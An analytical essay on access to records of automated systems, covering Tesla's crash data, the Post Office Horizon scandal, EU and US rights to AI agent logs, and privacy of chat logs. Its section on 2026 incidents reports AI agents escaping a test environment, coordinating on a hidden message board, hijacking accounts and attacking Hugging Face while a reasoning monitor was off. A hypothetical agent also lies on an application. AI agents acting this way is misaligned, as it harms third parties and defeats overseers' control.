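On 25 April 2019, a Tesla ran into a couple standing beside a parked truck in Key Largo, Florida. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver, George McGee, was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and had looked away to pick up a dropped phone. Angulo and the Benavides family sued Tesla. To show that Autopilot was partly to blame, they wanted the "collision snapshot", a log of what the car's cameras had detected just before the crash.

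Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, report that the car uploaded the snapshot to Tesla's servers straight after the crash, received confirmation, and marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely did. About two months later, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician gave him a thumb drive and told him the data on it was corrupted. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the snapshot, and they spent years trying to get it.

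However, the Florida Highway Patrol had kept the computers. In 2024, the plaintiffs' lawyers recovered them and hired a hacker, known online as greentheonly, who had long been extracting data from damaged Teslas. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot unit. The hacker objected that this could destroy the evidence, and after lengthy negotiations he worked from a copy. Within minutes he found data marked for deletion, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

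Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, said the company had been "clumsy" but had honestly believed the data was missing. He told the jury that Tesla would never have hidden it, because it proved that an attentive driver would have had time to react. An engineer on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the company's copy, though Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. The judge, Beth Bloom, found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she ordered the company to reimburse the plaintiffs for the cost of retrieving it.

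In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% liable and ordered it to pay $243 million, most of it as punishment. In February 2026, Bloom denied Tesla's request to throw out the verdict or hold a new trial. Tesla had said it would appeal.

Both sides thought the snapshot supported them. The car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. Tesla thought this showed that McGee could have reacted, while the plaintiffs pointed out that the car had not warned him that the road was ending. Someone familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data had probably affected the verdict significantly. If so, Tesla would have done better to produce the log at the start.

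That should make other companies more forthcoming, but only if they expect someone to find a second copy. Greentheonly said that Tesla has since tightened its controls and he could not extract the same data from a crash today. An agent like the one that screened Miller runs on company servers, so the police would have no crashed car with a copy of the data in it. The closest thing to a second copy would be the court-records company's own record of the search, which might show that the agent supplied no date of birth.

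### The Post Office's audit data

Most British post offices belong to sub-postmasters, who run them as small businesses under contract to the Post Office. From 1999 they had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system that Fujitsu built and maintained. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded that the sub-postmaster make it up, and it prosecuted many sub-postmasters for theft or false accounting. About 1,000 people across the UK were convicted, according to the public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams. The Post Office brought most of the cases itself, so it was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor.

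Fujitsu stored the audit data, a detailed record of activity on each branch's terminals. The Post Office could request extracts, but its contract allowed only 720 requests a year before it had to pay extra. Sub-postmasters could print reports in their branches but could not see the audit data or Fujitsu's log of known errors. If the Post Office suspended them, they usually lost access to the branch records too. In many cases, nobody examined the audit data before the Post Office brought charges.

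A change in the law made it much more damaging for sub-postmasters that Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence of any computer faults. Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in an English criminal court had to show that the computer had been working properly. After Parliament repealed that rule, courts presumed that a computer was reliable unless there was evidence to the contrary, and a sub-postmaster had to produce that evidence.

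Lee Castleton, who ran a Post Office branch in Bridlington, called the Post Office's helpline dozens of times about shortfalls he couldn't explain. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000. He couldn't afford a lawyer, lost in 2007, and went bankrupt when the court also ordered him to pay £321,000 in legal costs. Seema Misra had lawyers and an expert witness, who repeatedly asked for more data about Horizon's faults. A jury convicted her of theft in 2010, and she went to prison while pregnant. Afterwards, a Post Office lawyer wrote that he hoped her case would discourage other defendants from joining "the Horizon bashing bandwagon".

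Even the audit data could mislead someone who managed to get it. In 2013 Helen Rose, who investigated fraud for the Post Office, looked into a disputed transaction at a branch in Yorkshire. Horizon had reversed the transaction automatically, but the standard extract did not make this clear, so it looked as if the sub-postmaster had reversed it himself.

Alan Bates and 554 others obtained Fujitsu's internal records by suing the Post Office together, with money from a litigation funder. The Post Office at first resisted disclosing the log of known errors, which became some of the most important evidence. In December 2019, the High Court judge Peter Fraser ruled that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that its errors could cause shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing, which the Post Office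 had denied for years. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs took about £46 million of it, leaving roughly £21,000 per claimant.

The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021 and described the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose as an affront to the conscience of the court. While preparing for those appeals, the Post Office disclosed 2013 advice in which one of its own barristers warned that a key Fujitsu witness had not told the courts about bugs he knew of. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions in 2024. In the first volume of his report (2025), Williams concluded that senior people at the Post Office and Fujitsu had known, or should have known, that the original system could make errors. He also found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of what happened.

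The Horizon case supports the suspicious view of records, though Scott's officials gained power by studying their registers, whereas the Post Office often won without looking at the audit data because it could legally rely on Horizon's totals. The case also supports keeping records even when the people they concern can't yet see them. Fujitsu's records made it much easier for the claimants' expert to prove that the system was at fault, but some of the people this proof could have cleared had already died.

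### The 2026 OpenAI incidents

In July 2026, agents escaped an isolated test environment that OpenAI was using to measure how well its models could hack. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Neither company had the whole record. Hugging Face could see what the agents had done on its servers. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, including their written reasoning, and the contents of an unauthorised message board they had used to coordinate the attack.

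OpenAI held the fullest record of the attack on Hugging Face, but for days nobody there read it. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, reported it to the FBI, and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's side of the timeline. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the agents. They connected the agents to Hugging Face the next day, and the company publicly admitted its role on 21 July. An OpenAI team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the people handling a related security incident in early July had not understood how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI also has software that checks models' reasoning for misconduct, but it was not running on these tests. The company later concluded that the software's current version would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents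 breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI then invited in two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their access. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, on three visits between 29 July and 16 August according to METR (2026), and took no payment. They analysed 1.2 million message-board entries and about 1,300 transcripts. They could ask for more data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved. They used AI for most of the reading, which took about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free.

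For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators noted that this left gaps, so OpenAI gave them a broader set of 1,196, covering agents that had used the message board. The investigators substantially expanded and revised their report as more data arrived. Their findings therefore depended on OpenAI's willingness to keep giving them more records.

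OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. It covered 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards that agents had used during training in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions, mainly about how the agents had behaved and reasoned. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of these terms, though the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. Wijk and colleagues praise OpenAI's researchers as forthcoming and regard the exercise as an excellent precedent. It probably is one for the study of AI behaviour, but a person with private data on Hugging Face would want to know what the agents had taken, and the investigation did not cover the extent of the security breach.

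State governments did not have to accept OpenAI's terms. On 3 August, the attorneys general of 15 states, with the Iowa Attorney General (2026) as first signatory, asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material. These included everything about the intrusion and how OpenAI discovered it, any earlier unauthorised access to other systems, notes that agents had left for future versions of themselves, and staff concerns about testing. The attorneys general warned OpenAI that courts could penalise it if it did not preserve the material, but they did not yet ask to see any of it.

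Alabama announced a subpoena of OpenAI on 24 August in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) ordered the company to list every website, account and computer system involved in the July intrusion, and to produce documents showing all harm to any person. If a relevant document no longer existed, OpenAI had to say who had destroyed it and why. The subpoena also demanded the name of every employee who had raised a safety concern about model testing. Investigators may need those employees as witnesses, but some may have preferred to stay anonymous. The earlier letter had at least told OpenAI not to punish staff for protected whistleblowing.

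In September, US Senator Richard Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had denied the investigators anything they requested. Blumenthal (2026) also asked for a list of every website the agents had used to coordinate, and an explanation of how the company had missed nearly 20,000 messages the agents had posted on public websites.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, while publicly disclosing only 27 of these incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). It also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the complaint "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Bot Mutiny, *California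 Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack*, 2026).

OpenAI is right that the problem extends beyond one company. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents and that METR had documented dozens more across the major AI companies. But incidents elsewhere don't rebut the charge that OpenAI's disclosure was incomplete. If California's figures are correct, the state learned of more than 50 incidents that OpenAI had not made public. Some may have affected nobody outside the company, but outsiders had no way to check.

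Outsiders discovered other incidents themselves. Reuters reported in *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (Claims Journal, 2026) that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face users' accounts in May. OpenAI said that its August report had covered the event and that it had privately notified Hugging Face of his findings, but the researchers thought the activity went beyond what the report described. At RubyGems, a repository of software packages, OpenAI's staff reportedly learned that their agents were responsible only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, had found the activity. Asking OpenAI for its records there would have been useless at first, because the company didn't know it had any relevant ones.

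Hugging Face had its own forensic evidence and direct contact with OpenAI, and it determined that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. The owner of a hijacked account had neither, and would have to rely on Hugging Face, OpenAI or a researcher like Wiedermann-Moeller to tell her about the hijacking. The list that Alabama demanded might include her account, but OpenAI has to send it to the attorney general, who may not share it with her.

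### Who held the records, and what it took to get them

In all four cases, the organisation under suspicion or its contractor held the fullest record. The people who wanted it faced very different costs and delays.

| Case | Record holder | Cost of access | Delay | Who forced disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Police body cameras | Police departments | From nothing to nearly $16,000 per video, or a lawsuit | About a week in Akron, nearly six years for the Chauvin videos | Lawmakers, judges and public pressure |
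| *Benavides v. Tesla* | Tesla, with a second copy in the car | A lawsuit and a hired expert | Five and a half years | The plaintiffs, using the second copy |
| Post Office Horizon | Fujitsu, for the Post Office | About £46 million in legal and funding costs | Up to 20 years | 555 claimants and the High Court |
| OpenAI's agents | OpenAI, with traces at Hugging Face and other sites | About $400,000 in computing for one outside investigation, paid by OpenAI | Days for Hugging Face, months for some others | Hugging Face, outside researchers and state attorneys general |

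Disclosure seems to come faster when someone else has part of the record. Hugging Face had its own evidence and learned who was responsible within days of announcing the attack. The Tesla plaintiffs could not make progress until they recovered the car's computers. The sub-postmasters had no comparable evidence and waited longest, which is one argument for giving an independent party custody of agent logs. Four well-known cases can't prove this pattern and are probably unrepresentative, because the news rarely covers people who never obtain a record or companies that hand one over when asked.

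The power to force disclosure usually came from a court or a prosecutor. EU courts are about to gain a similar power in product liability cases, but they can use it only after a claimant brings a case. The Tesla plaintiffs' claim was large enough to justify years of work by specialist lawyers. Miller has lost a flat and perhaps an application fee, which is less than a lawyer would charge for the first few letters to the screening company.

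She also can't count on a severe penalty if the company loses its log. Bloom made Tesla pay the cost of recovering the snapshot but imposed no further penalty because there wasn't sufficient evidence of intent. The jury may have punished Tesla more heavily for the missing data, but most disputes never reach a jury. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days under a standard policy, before anyone complains, would be even harder to accuse of destroying evidence.

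The sub-postmasters made their small claims affordable by suing together, as did the tenants who joined Mary Louis against SafeRent. Miller could in principle join the other 89 people whom the agent matched to a stranger's eviction. But the only list of those people is in the screening company's logs, so she would need the logs to find the people who could share the cost of suing for the logs.

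## What current law lets each party see

Joan Miller would not have to sue for the log if a statute entitled her to read it. US and EU law both give a person in her position a right to see some of what the log contains, but not all of it. Miller lives in the United States, so the EU example here assumes that the same landlord, screening company and agent had turned her down for a flat in Dublin.

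### Whether the AI Act covers tenant screening

The logging duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to "high-risk" systems. The Act's third annex lists the uses that count as high-risk, and it does not mention private landlords by name. One entry covers systems that assess people for public benefits on behalf of public authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) includes social housing among those benefits. Another entry covers systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness, unless their main purpose is to detect fraud.

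The draft defines creditworthiness as the ability and willingness to pay for services or credit, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026), a briefing from an Irish law firm. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the draft treats housing as an essential service. Miller's agent is probably high-risk because it compares credit scores with a minimum of 620 and searches for evictions, many of which follow unpaid rent. A tool that checked only criminal records probably would not be high-risk. McCann FitzGerald cautions that a system affecting an essential service is high-risk only if it also matches one of the listed uses.

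The Act exempts some preparatory work, such as indexing application files, but the exemption never covers software that profiles people. The screening company might argue that its agent only prepares a decision for the lettings manager, but it would still not be exempt, because judging automatically whether Miller will pay her rent is profiling. All this rests on a draft that will not bind anyone even in its final form, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

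### What companies must record, and from when

Article 12 of the Act requires automatic recording of events throughout a system's life. It lists minimum contents for the logs only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, and these include the identity of the people who checked each match. It has no such list for tenant screening, so a log without search terms or approvals might comply. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, likewise criticizes the article for not specifying which records would settle a particular claim about an agent, such as the landlord's promise that a person approves every rejection.

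Articles 19 and 26 require the "provider" (the company that puts the system on the market, usually the developer) and the deployer to each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. If Miller complained in the sixth week, the log should still exist, though the provider won't have a copy if it never received one.

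If the AI company sold a general-purpose agent and the screening company turned it into a credit-checking system, the screening company would become the provider and take over the provider's duties. The AI company would normally still have to supply technical information and access, unless it had clearly told customers not to turn its product into a high-risk system.

None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under the amended text, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the third annex, including credit checks, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

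Even then, many systems will be exempt. The Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. A system counts as already on the market if the first copy of its type went on sale before that date. If the screening company launches its agent in November 2027, it could sign up new landlords in 2030 without meeting the logging rules, provided it had not significantly changed the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Agents change often, so they may not stay exempt for long, but the company has a reason to describe each update as minor.

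### What regulators can demand

A provider must give the authorities access to its logs if they request it to check compliance, as the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen explains. Some countries have been slow to appoint those authorities. When FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) appeared, only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had notified the Commission of their final choice of contact point, and three more countries' choices were still provisional.

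Two regulators could be responsible for Miller's case. The Commission's AI Office supervises a company that built both an agent and its underlying model, while national authorities supervise other companies that use the agent. The AI Office might therefore supervise the AI company, and an Irish authority the screening company. The AI Office can inspect premises, copy records and order a company to retain documents, which would stop the company from deleting logs during an investigation.

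The European Union's amending law lets the AI Office use information it collects under these powers only for the purposes of the AI Act. This limit should prevent the kind of reuse that made the Dutch population register dangerous, but it probably also prevents the office from giving Miller evidence for a housing claim. The company under investigation can see the office's file, subject to confidentiality, but the new rules give complainants no equivalent right. Any fines go into the EU budget. Miller can complain to a regulator, and the AI Office must publish its decisions against companies, so she might eventually read that the search was defective.

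Equality bodies have a better way to get records than she does. A public body that enforces discrimination law can ask the AI Act regulator for the records it needs, and the regulator must obtain them from the company if necessary. The body could then check the 90 mismatched applicants for signs of discrimination.

Companies must also report serious incidents, which can include breaches of fundamental rights. According to a guide from aai-institute, a deployer tells the provider first and then the distributor and the authorities, but the guide doesn't list the people harmed among those to be told.

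### Notice, and what an explanation adds

From December 2027, anyone who uses a high-risk system listed in Annex III to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that it is being used. This notice would fix the first point at which Miller's claim would probably fail. Employers must also warn workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them at work. The lettings manager might not be warned, because the agent assesses tenants rather than her, even though its log records how long she takes.

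Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer that made the decision must give the explanation. Under the Act's broad definition of "deployer", that is the landlord, who may know only that the agent proposed a rejection.

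Miller might learn from an honest explanation that court records showed an eviction in 2024, and that the landlord rejects anyone evicted in the past five years. She would know at once that the eviction was not hers. She would also know the landlord's rule, which she might not get by asking for her personal data. If a scoring program had combined forty factors, a log could contain all forty without showing which one had counted against her.

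But explanations come after the decision, often from someone who has to defend it. The landlord might cite only an "unsatisfactory rental history", leaving Miller nothing specific to dispute. The log would show the careless search and the hasty approval, which the landlord has no reason to volunteer. Miller could win back the flat with a good explanation alone, but she would probably need the log to win damages from the right company.

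It is unclear whether she can use Article 86 yet. The amending law postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, and the European Commission's *Article 86* page places the right to an explanation in Chapter IX, which suggests the right took effect on 2 August 2026. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. A company could reasonably argue that no system counts as high-risk before December 2027. The exemption for older systems would also cover Article 86, since it limits the application of the whole Act.

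### Data protection requests

Miller could already use the right of access that the Uber and Ola drivers relied on. It comes from Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied to all kinds of software since 2018. The first copy of her data is free, and the company normally has one month to respond, or up to three months if the request is complex.

The right covers only the data about Miller, not the whole log. In a 2023 case about an Austrian credit agency, the Court of Justice ruled that people must receive a faithful and intelligible copy of their data, including extracts from documents or databases when they need them to exercise their rights. Miller should therefore receive her credit report, the eviction record that the agent attached to her, and probably the agent's written reasoning about her. The company might black out the other Joan Miller's date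 of birth to protect that woman's privacy, but Miller would still recognise that the eviction was not hers.

In 2023 the court also ruled on access to logs. A customer and former employee of a Finnish bank wanted to know who had looked at his account. The court held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of those checks, but not normally to the employees' names. Miller could probably learn when somebody reviewed her application, but not who reviewed it.

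Under the GDPR she can also have inaccurate data corrected. If a decision that significantly affects her was wholly automated, she can usually demand that a person reconsider it, and she is entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". These rights may apply despite the lettings manager's approval. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under an earlier ruling, producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. The four-second review suggests that the landlord relied heavily on the score, and the Amsterdam appeal court had already discounted Uber's human checks as symbolic.

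The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes a case in which the court clarified what such a person must receive. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. Dun & Bradstreet had to describe how it had used her data, and could do so by showing how different data would have changed the result. For Miller, that might mean telling her that the agent would not have proposed a rejection if not for the eviction.

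Dun & Bradstreet had objected that this would reveal trade secrets. A company with such an objection must now show the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests. National law may not exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake, according to the court's statement on Lawyers Week. The ruling helps people in Miller's position, but it came three years after the Austrian court referred its questions, in a dispute over a phone contract that would have cost €10 a month, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*.

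In November 2025 the Commission proposed letting companies refuse access requests, or charge a fee for them, when people abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. At present a person's motive rarely matters. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a patient could get a free copy of his dental records even though he wanted them for a possible claim against the dentist. Under the proposal, a company might call Miller's request abusive because her aim was to get a flat or prepare a lawsuit. The proposal is in a separate bill from the July 2026 amendments, which left the GDPR's access rights intact.

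### Stronger rights for platform workers and injured consumers

People who work through apps such as Uber should soon have much firmer rights than tenants. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. The directive requires platforms to tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them. A human must make any decision to close or suspend an account, and the platform must give written reasons. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply. The platform must quickly reverse a decision that infringed the worker's rights, or pay compensation if that is impossible.

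A driver with a wrongly closed account could therefore be working again within weeks, whereas the Uber and Ola drivers spent about three years in court. Larger platforms must also pay for an expert to help workers' representatives understand the software. These protections don't cover Miller, because she was looking for a home, not working through a platform.

The new Product Liability Directive has the strongest rules on evidence. It treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person who presents a plausible claim can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The same presumption can apply if the product lacked legally required logging. If these rules had covered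 the Florida crash, Tesla's failure to produce the collision snapshot could have counted directly against it.

But the directive provides compensation only for death, injury, property damage and loss of data. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, so Miller might have a claim if the rejection made her ill, though not for losing the flat. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems in a wider range of cases, but abandoned it in 2025.

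Even with access to the evidence, it isn't always clear who should pay. In *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, Stan (2026) finds no clear legal answer for agents that break into other companies without being told to. Miller's case is easier because the landlord and the screening company both chose to use the agent on applicants.

### What American law gives Miller

In the United States, Miller's best protection is the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. It covers companies that gather information about people and supply it to landlords, whether or not they use AI. A landlord who rejects an applicant partly because of a report from one of these companies must say so, name the company, and explain the applicant's right to get a free copy and dispute mistakes. If nobody told Miller this, in the rejection email or otherwise, the landlord broke the law.

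Her copy should show the eviction. She can then dispute it, and the screening company usually has 30 days to investigate and correct its file. She would not see the agent's search terms or the manager's approval time, but she wouldn't need them to prove that the eviction belonged to someone else. For a simple mistake like this, a law written half a century before AI agents helps her more in practice than the AI Act currently would.

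A correction still doesn't reopen the landlord's decision, and the flat may be gone within the 30 days, as happened to Chris Robinson. Agents could also widen a gap in the act. If the landlord used its own agent to search public court records directly, there might be no screening company for the act to cover.

If Miller sues, she can use *discovery*, which requires each side to hand over relevant material in proportion to what is at stake. She could get the whole log this way, and discovery in a class action might reveal the other 89 applicants. The act requires screening companies to follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy", and a company that loses must pay her lawyer's fees, so a lawyer might take a case that would otherwise be too small. But discovery can produce only what still exists, and a company normally doesn't have to start preserving evidence until it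 expects a lawsuit.

The newest American AI laws would not help her. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, deal with catastrophes that the most powerful models might cause. Under California's law, the largest developers must publish their safety plans and a report on each new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York allows 72 hours for incident reports.

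California exempts the incident reports from its public records law, so the public will see only anonymised annual summaries. Neither state routinely requires developers to send an agent's log to officials, and wrongly rejecting someone's application to rent a flat is far too minor to count as an incident.

### Each party's rights in Miller's case

The entries for Dublin assume that the AI Act covers the agent and that the postponed rules have taken effect. "Remedy" means a new decision, compensation or a penalty.

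| Party | Notice | Log | Explanation | Correction | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miller in Dublin | That the landlord used an AI system | Her own data, usually within a month | From the landlord, or under the GDPR if the decision was in effect automated | Can have false data corrected | Human review of an automated decision, or a claim for damages |
| Miller in the United States | That a screening report counted against her, and whose it was | Her file, but the agent's steps only if she sues | No general right | Can dispute the eviction, usually with an answer in 30 days | Damages and legal fees if she wins, but no right to the flat |
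| Landlord | Already knows | Whatever the product or contract provides | Must give one in Dublin | Can ask the screening company to check | Can reverse the rejection at any time |
| Screening company | Already knows | Everything it chose or had to record | Can reconstruct one from the log | Can repair the search | Can use the log in its defence |
| AI company | May hear of the error only through a complaint or incident report | Whatever reaches its servers | Can examine how its model behaved | Can change the model | Can use its own records in its defence |
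| Regulator | Complaints, and incident reports in Dublin | On demand, within its legal powers | Can demand one | Can order changes | Can seek or impose penalties |

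## When agent logs become records about people

Most of these rights are useless once the screening company has deleted its log. But privacy advocates worry that anyone who keeps a record about people may later use it against them, so the safest log for those people is sometimes a short one, or none at all. The security expert Bruce Schneier has called stored data a "toxic asset". The Dutch acted on the worry about misuse when they dropped religion from their population register after the war. European data protection law applies the same idea more generally. Companies may collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and should keep it no longer than that purpose requires.

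The messaging service Signal shows how well keeping few records can protect people. In 2016 a federal grand jury in Virginia demanded Signal's records on two phone numbers. Signal could supply only the dates when an account was opened and last connected, because it kept almost nothing else. The account's owner did not have to rely on Signal's lawyers or its willingness to resist.

### What a log reveals about the person using the agent

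Suppose Joan Miller, so far the subject of somebody else's agent, now uses one of her own to find another flat and lets it read her email, calendar and bank statements. She tells it she needs to live near a dialysis clinic and can pay $1,600 a month but would rather offer $1,400. The agent writes to eleven landlords and asks her sister to act as guarantor. On one application it states that Miller has no pets, although it has just read an email from her vet that suggests she has one.

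The log of that run reveals an illness, her highest price, her sister's part in the plan and a false statement in her name. A chatbot would have only the information she typed. The agent searched her accounts by itself, so its log also contains things she never thought to tell it and messages from people who don't know the agent exists.

The company that runs the agent might keep all this for a harmless reason, such as fixing errors. But a landlord who learned about the $1,600 would have no reason to accept $1,400, and one who wanted to evict her later could use the statement about pets. The company can promise not to show landlords the log, but a court could order it to do so, and a new owner of the company might not keep the promise.

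People also tend to overestimate how private these conversations are. Bradley Heppner, a defendant in a New York fraud case, used Claude to think through his defence, and the FBI seized the resulting documents from him. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could use them, because American law's protection for confidential talks with a lawyer does not cover talks with Claude.

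### Chats that a court orders a company to keep

OpenAI normally erases a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days of the user deleting it. The New York Times, which is suing the company for copyright infringement, wanted to know how often ChatGPT had reproduced its articles. The Times argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around its paywall might be especially likely to delete their conversations. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete.

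The order reached people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. One of them asked to intervene, arguing that the order amounted to mass surveillance. Wang refused the request and did not accept that preserving evidence for a lawsuit was surveillance. The order did not affect OpenAI's enterprise and education customers, or businesses whose agreements barred OpenAI from storing their data. Large customers had therefore bargained for a protection that ordinary users could not get by pressing "delete". OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted data ended in September 2025, but the plaintiffs kept access to what it had already saved.

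They also wanted to read some of the conversations, and first asked for 120 million. OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats, but in November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. He reasoned that users had given their messages to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose phones the government taps.

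OpenAI said that at least 99.99% of the 20 million chats had nothing to do with the case, which would leave at most 2,000 relevant ones. The plaintiffs reasonably answered that they also needed ordinary conversations, to work out how common copying was and to test OpenAI's defence that its use of their articles was fair. A random sample was a sensible way to do that, and a court order limited who could see it. The order to preserve every deleted chat is harder to justify, because it exposed far more people and the plaintiffs were never going to read most of what it saved.

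Removing names only partly protects people. A user who pastes in her CV has identified herself in the text, and a long agent log would be even harder to anonymize. With her name removed, Miller's log would still show that she was a dialysis patient who had a cat and was looking for a flat near a particular clinic.

### Chats that a bankrupt company sells

Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The company still had a popular app, its AI models and a huge number of private conversations.

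Under American law, a bankrupt company whose privacy policy forbids selling personal data can sell it only if the sale is consistent with the policy, or if a judge approves the sale after an independent consumer privacy ombudsman has had a chance to review it. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies asked for an ombudsman and called Character.AI's policy "ambiguous" about whether the company could sell chats. But the chatbot could tell users who asked that nobody would share their conversations without their "explicit permission."

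The court agreed to the request, and the office chose Lucy Thompson, a data privacy expert, according to *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026), a statement from Oregon's Department of Justice. Thompson must report on the privacy problems and propose protections before the company sells anything (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale*, 2026). She advises the judge but cannot block a sale.

The first public bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that its contract depended on a court order transferring the chats without further consent from users. The company was registered in Delaware one day before Character.AI selected it, and Character.AI tried to keep its backer secret. The judge approved it as the opening bidder only on condition that it name the backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New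 York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

On 23 November, 42 attorneys general objected to the terms of the sale. *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) sets out their case. The sale covered chats from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some users had discussed self-harm or eating disorders with characters that posed as therapists. Each chat came with the user's profile and internet address, and sometimes with a risk score that Character.AI had assigned. The buyer would not have to honour deletion requests and could pass the data on. Bidders had received information about the company's safety failures that neither the court nor the users had seen.

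Smirks and Pangs won the auction with $24.7 million in cash, against an opening bid of $10 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai valued the whole offer at more than $32 million and denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. The chats would move with the app so people could keep using their accounts, but no data from under-18 accounts would move. The sale still needs the judge's approval, and the court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

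Many users would be upset to lose their chat histories, as Character.AI says, but the buyer could keep the app running and still accept the old privacy promises, or let people delete their chats before the transfer. Excluding minors is a real improvement on the terms the states attacked, though it depends on the company knowing which users are minors. If a 14-year-old claimed to be 19 when she signed up, her chats could still go to the buyer.

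Users had no say in the auction, so they depended on intermediaries who could object in court. The company behind Miller's flat-hunting agent could also go bankrupt, and its logs would be worth more to some buyers than chats with fictional characters. A firm that sells data to landlords might pay well to know the highest rent that thousands of tenants would accept.

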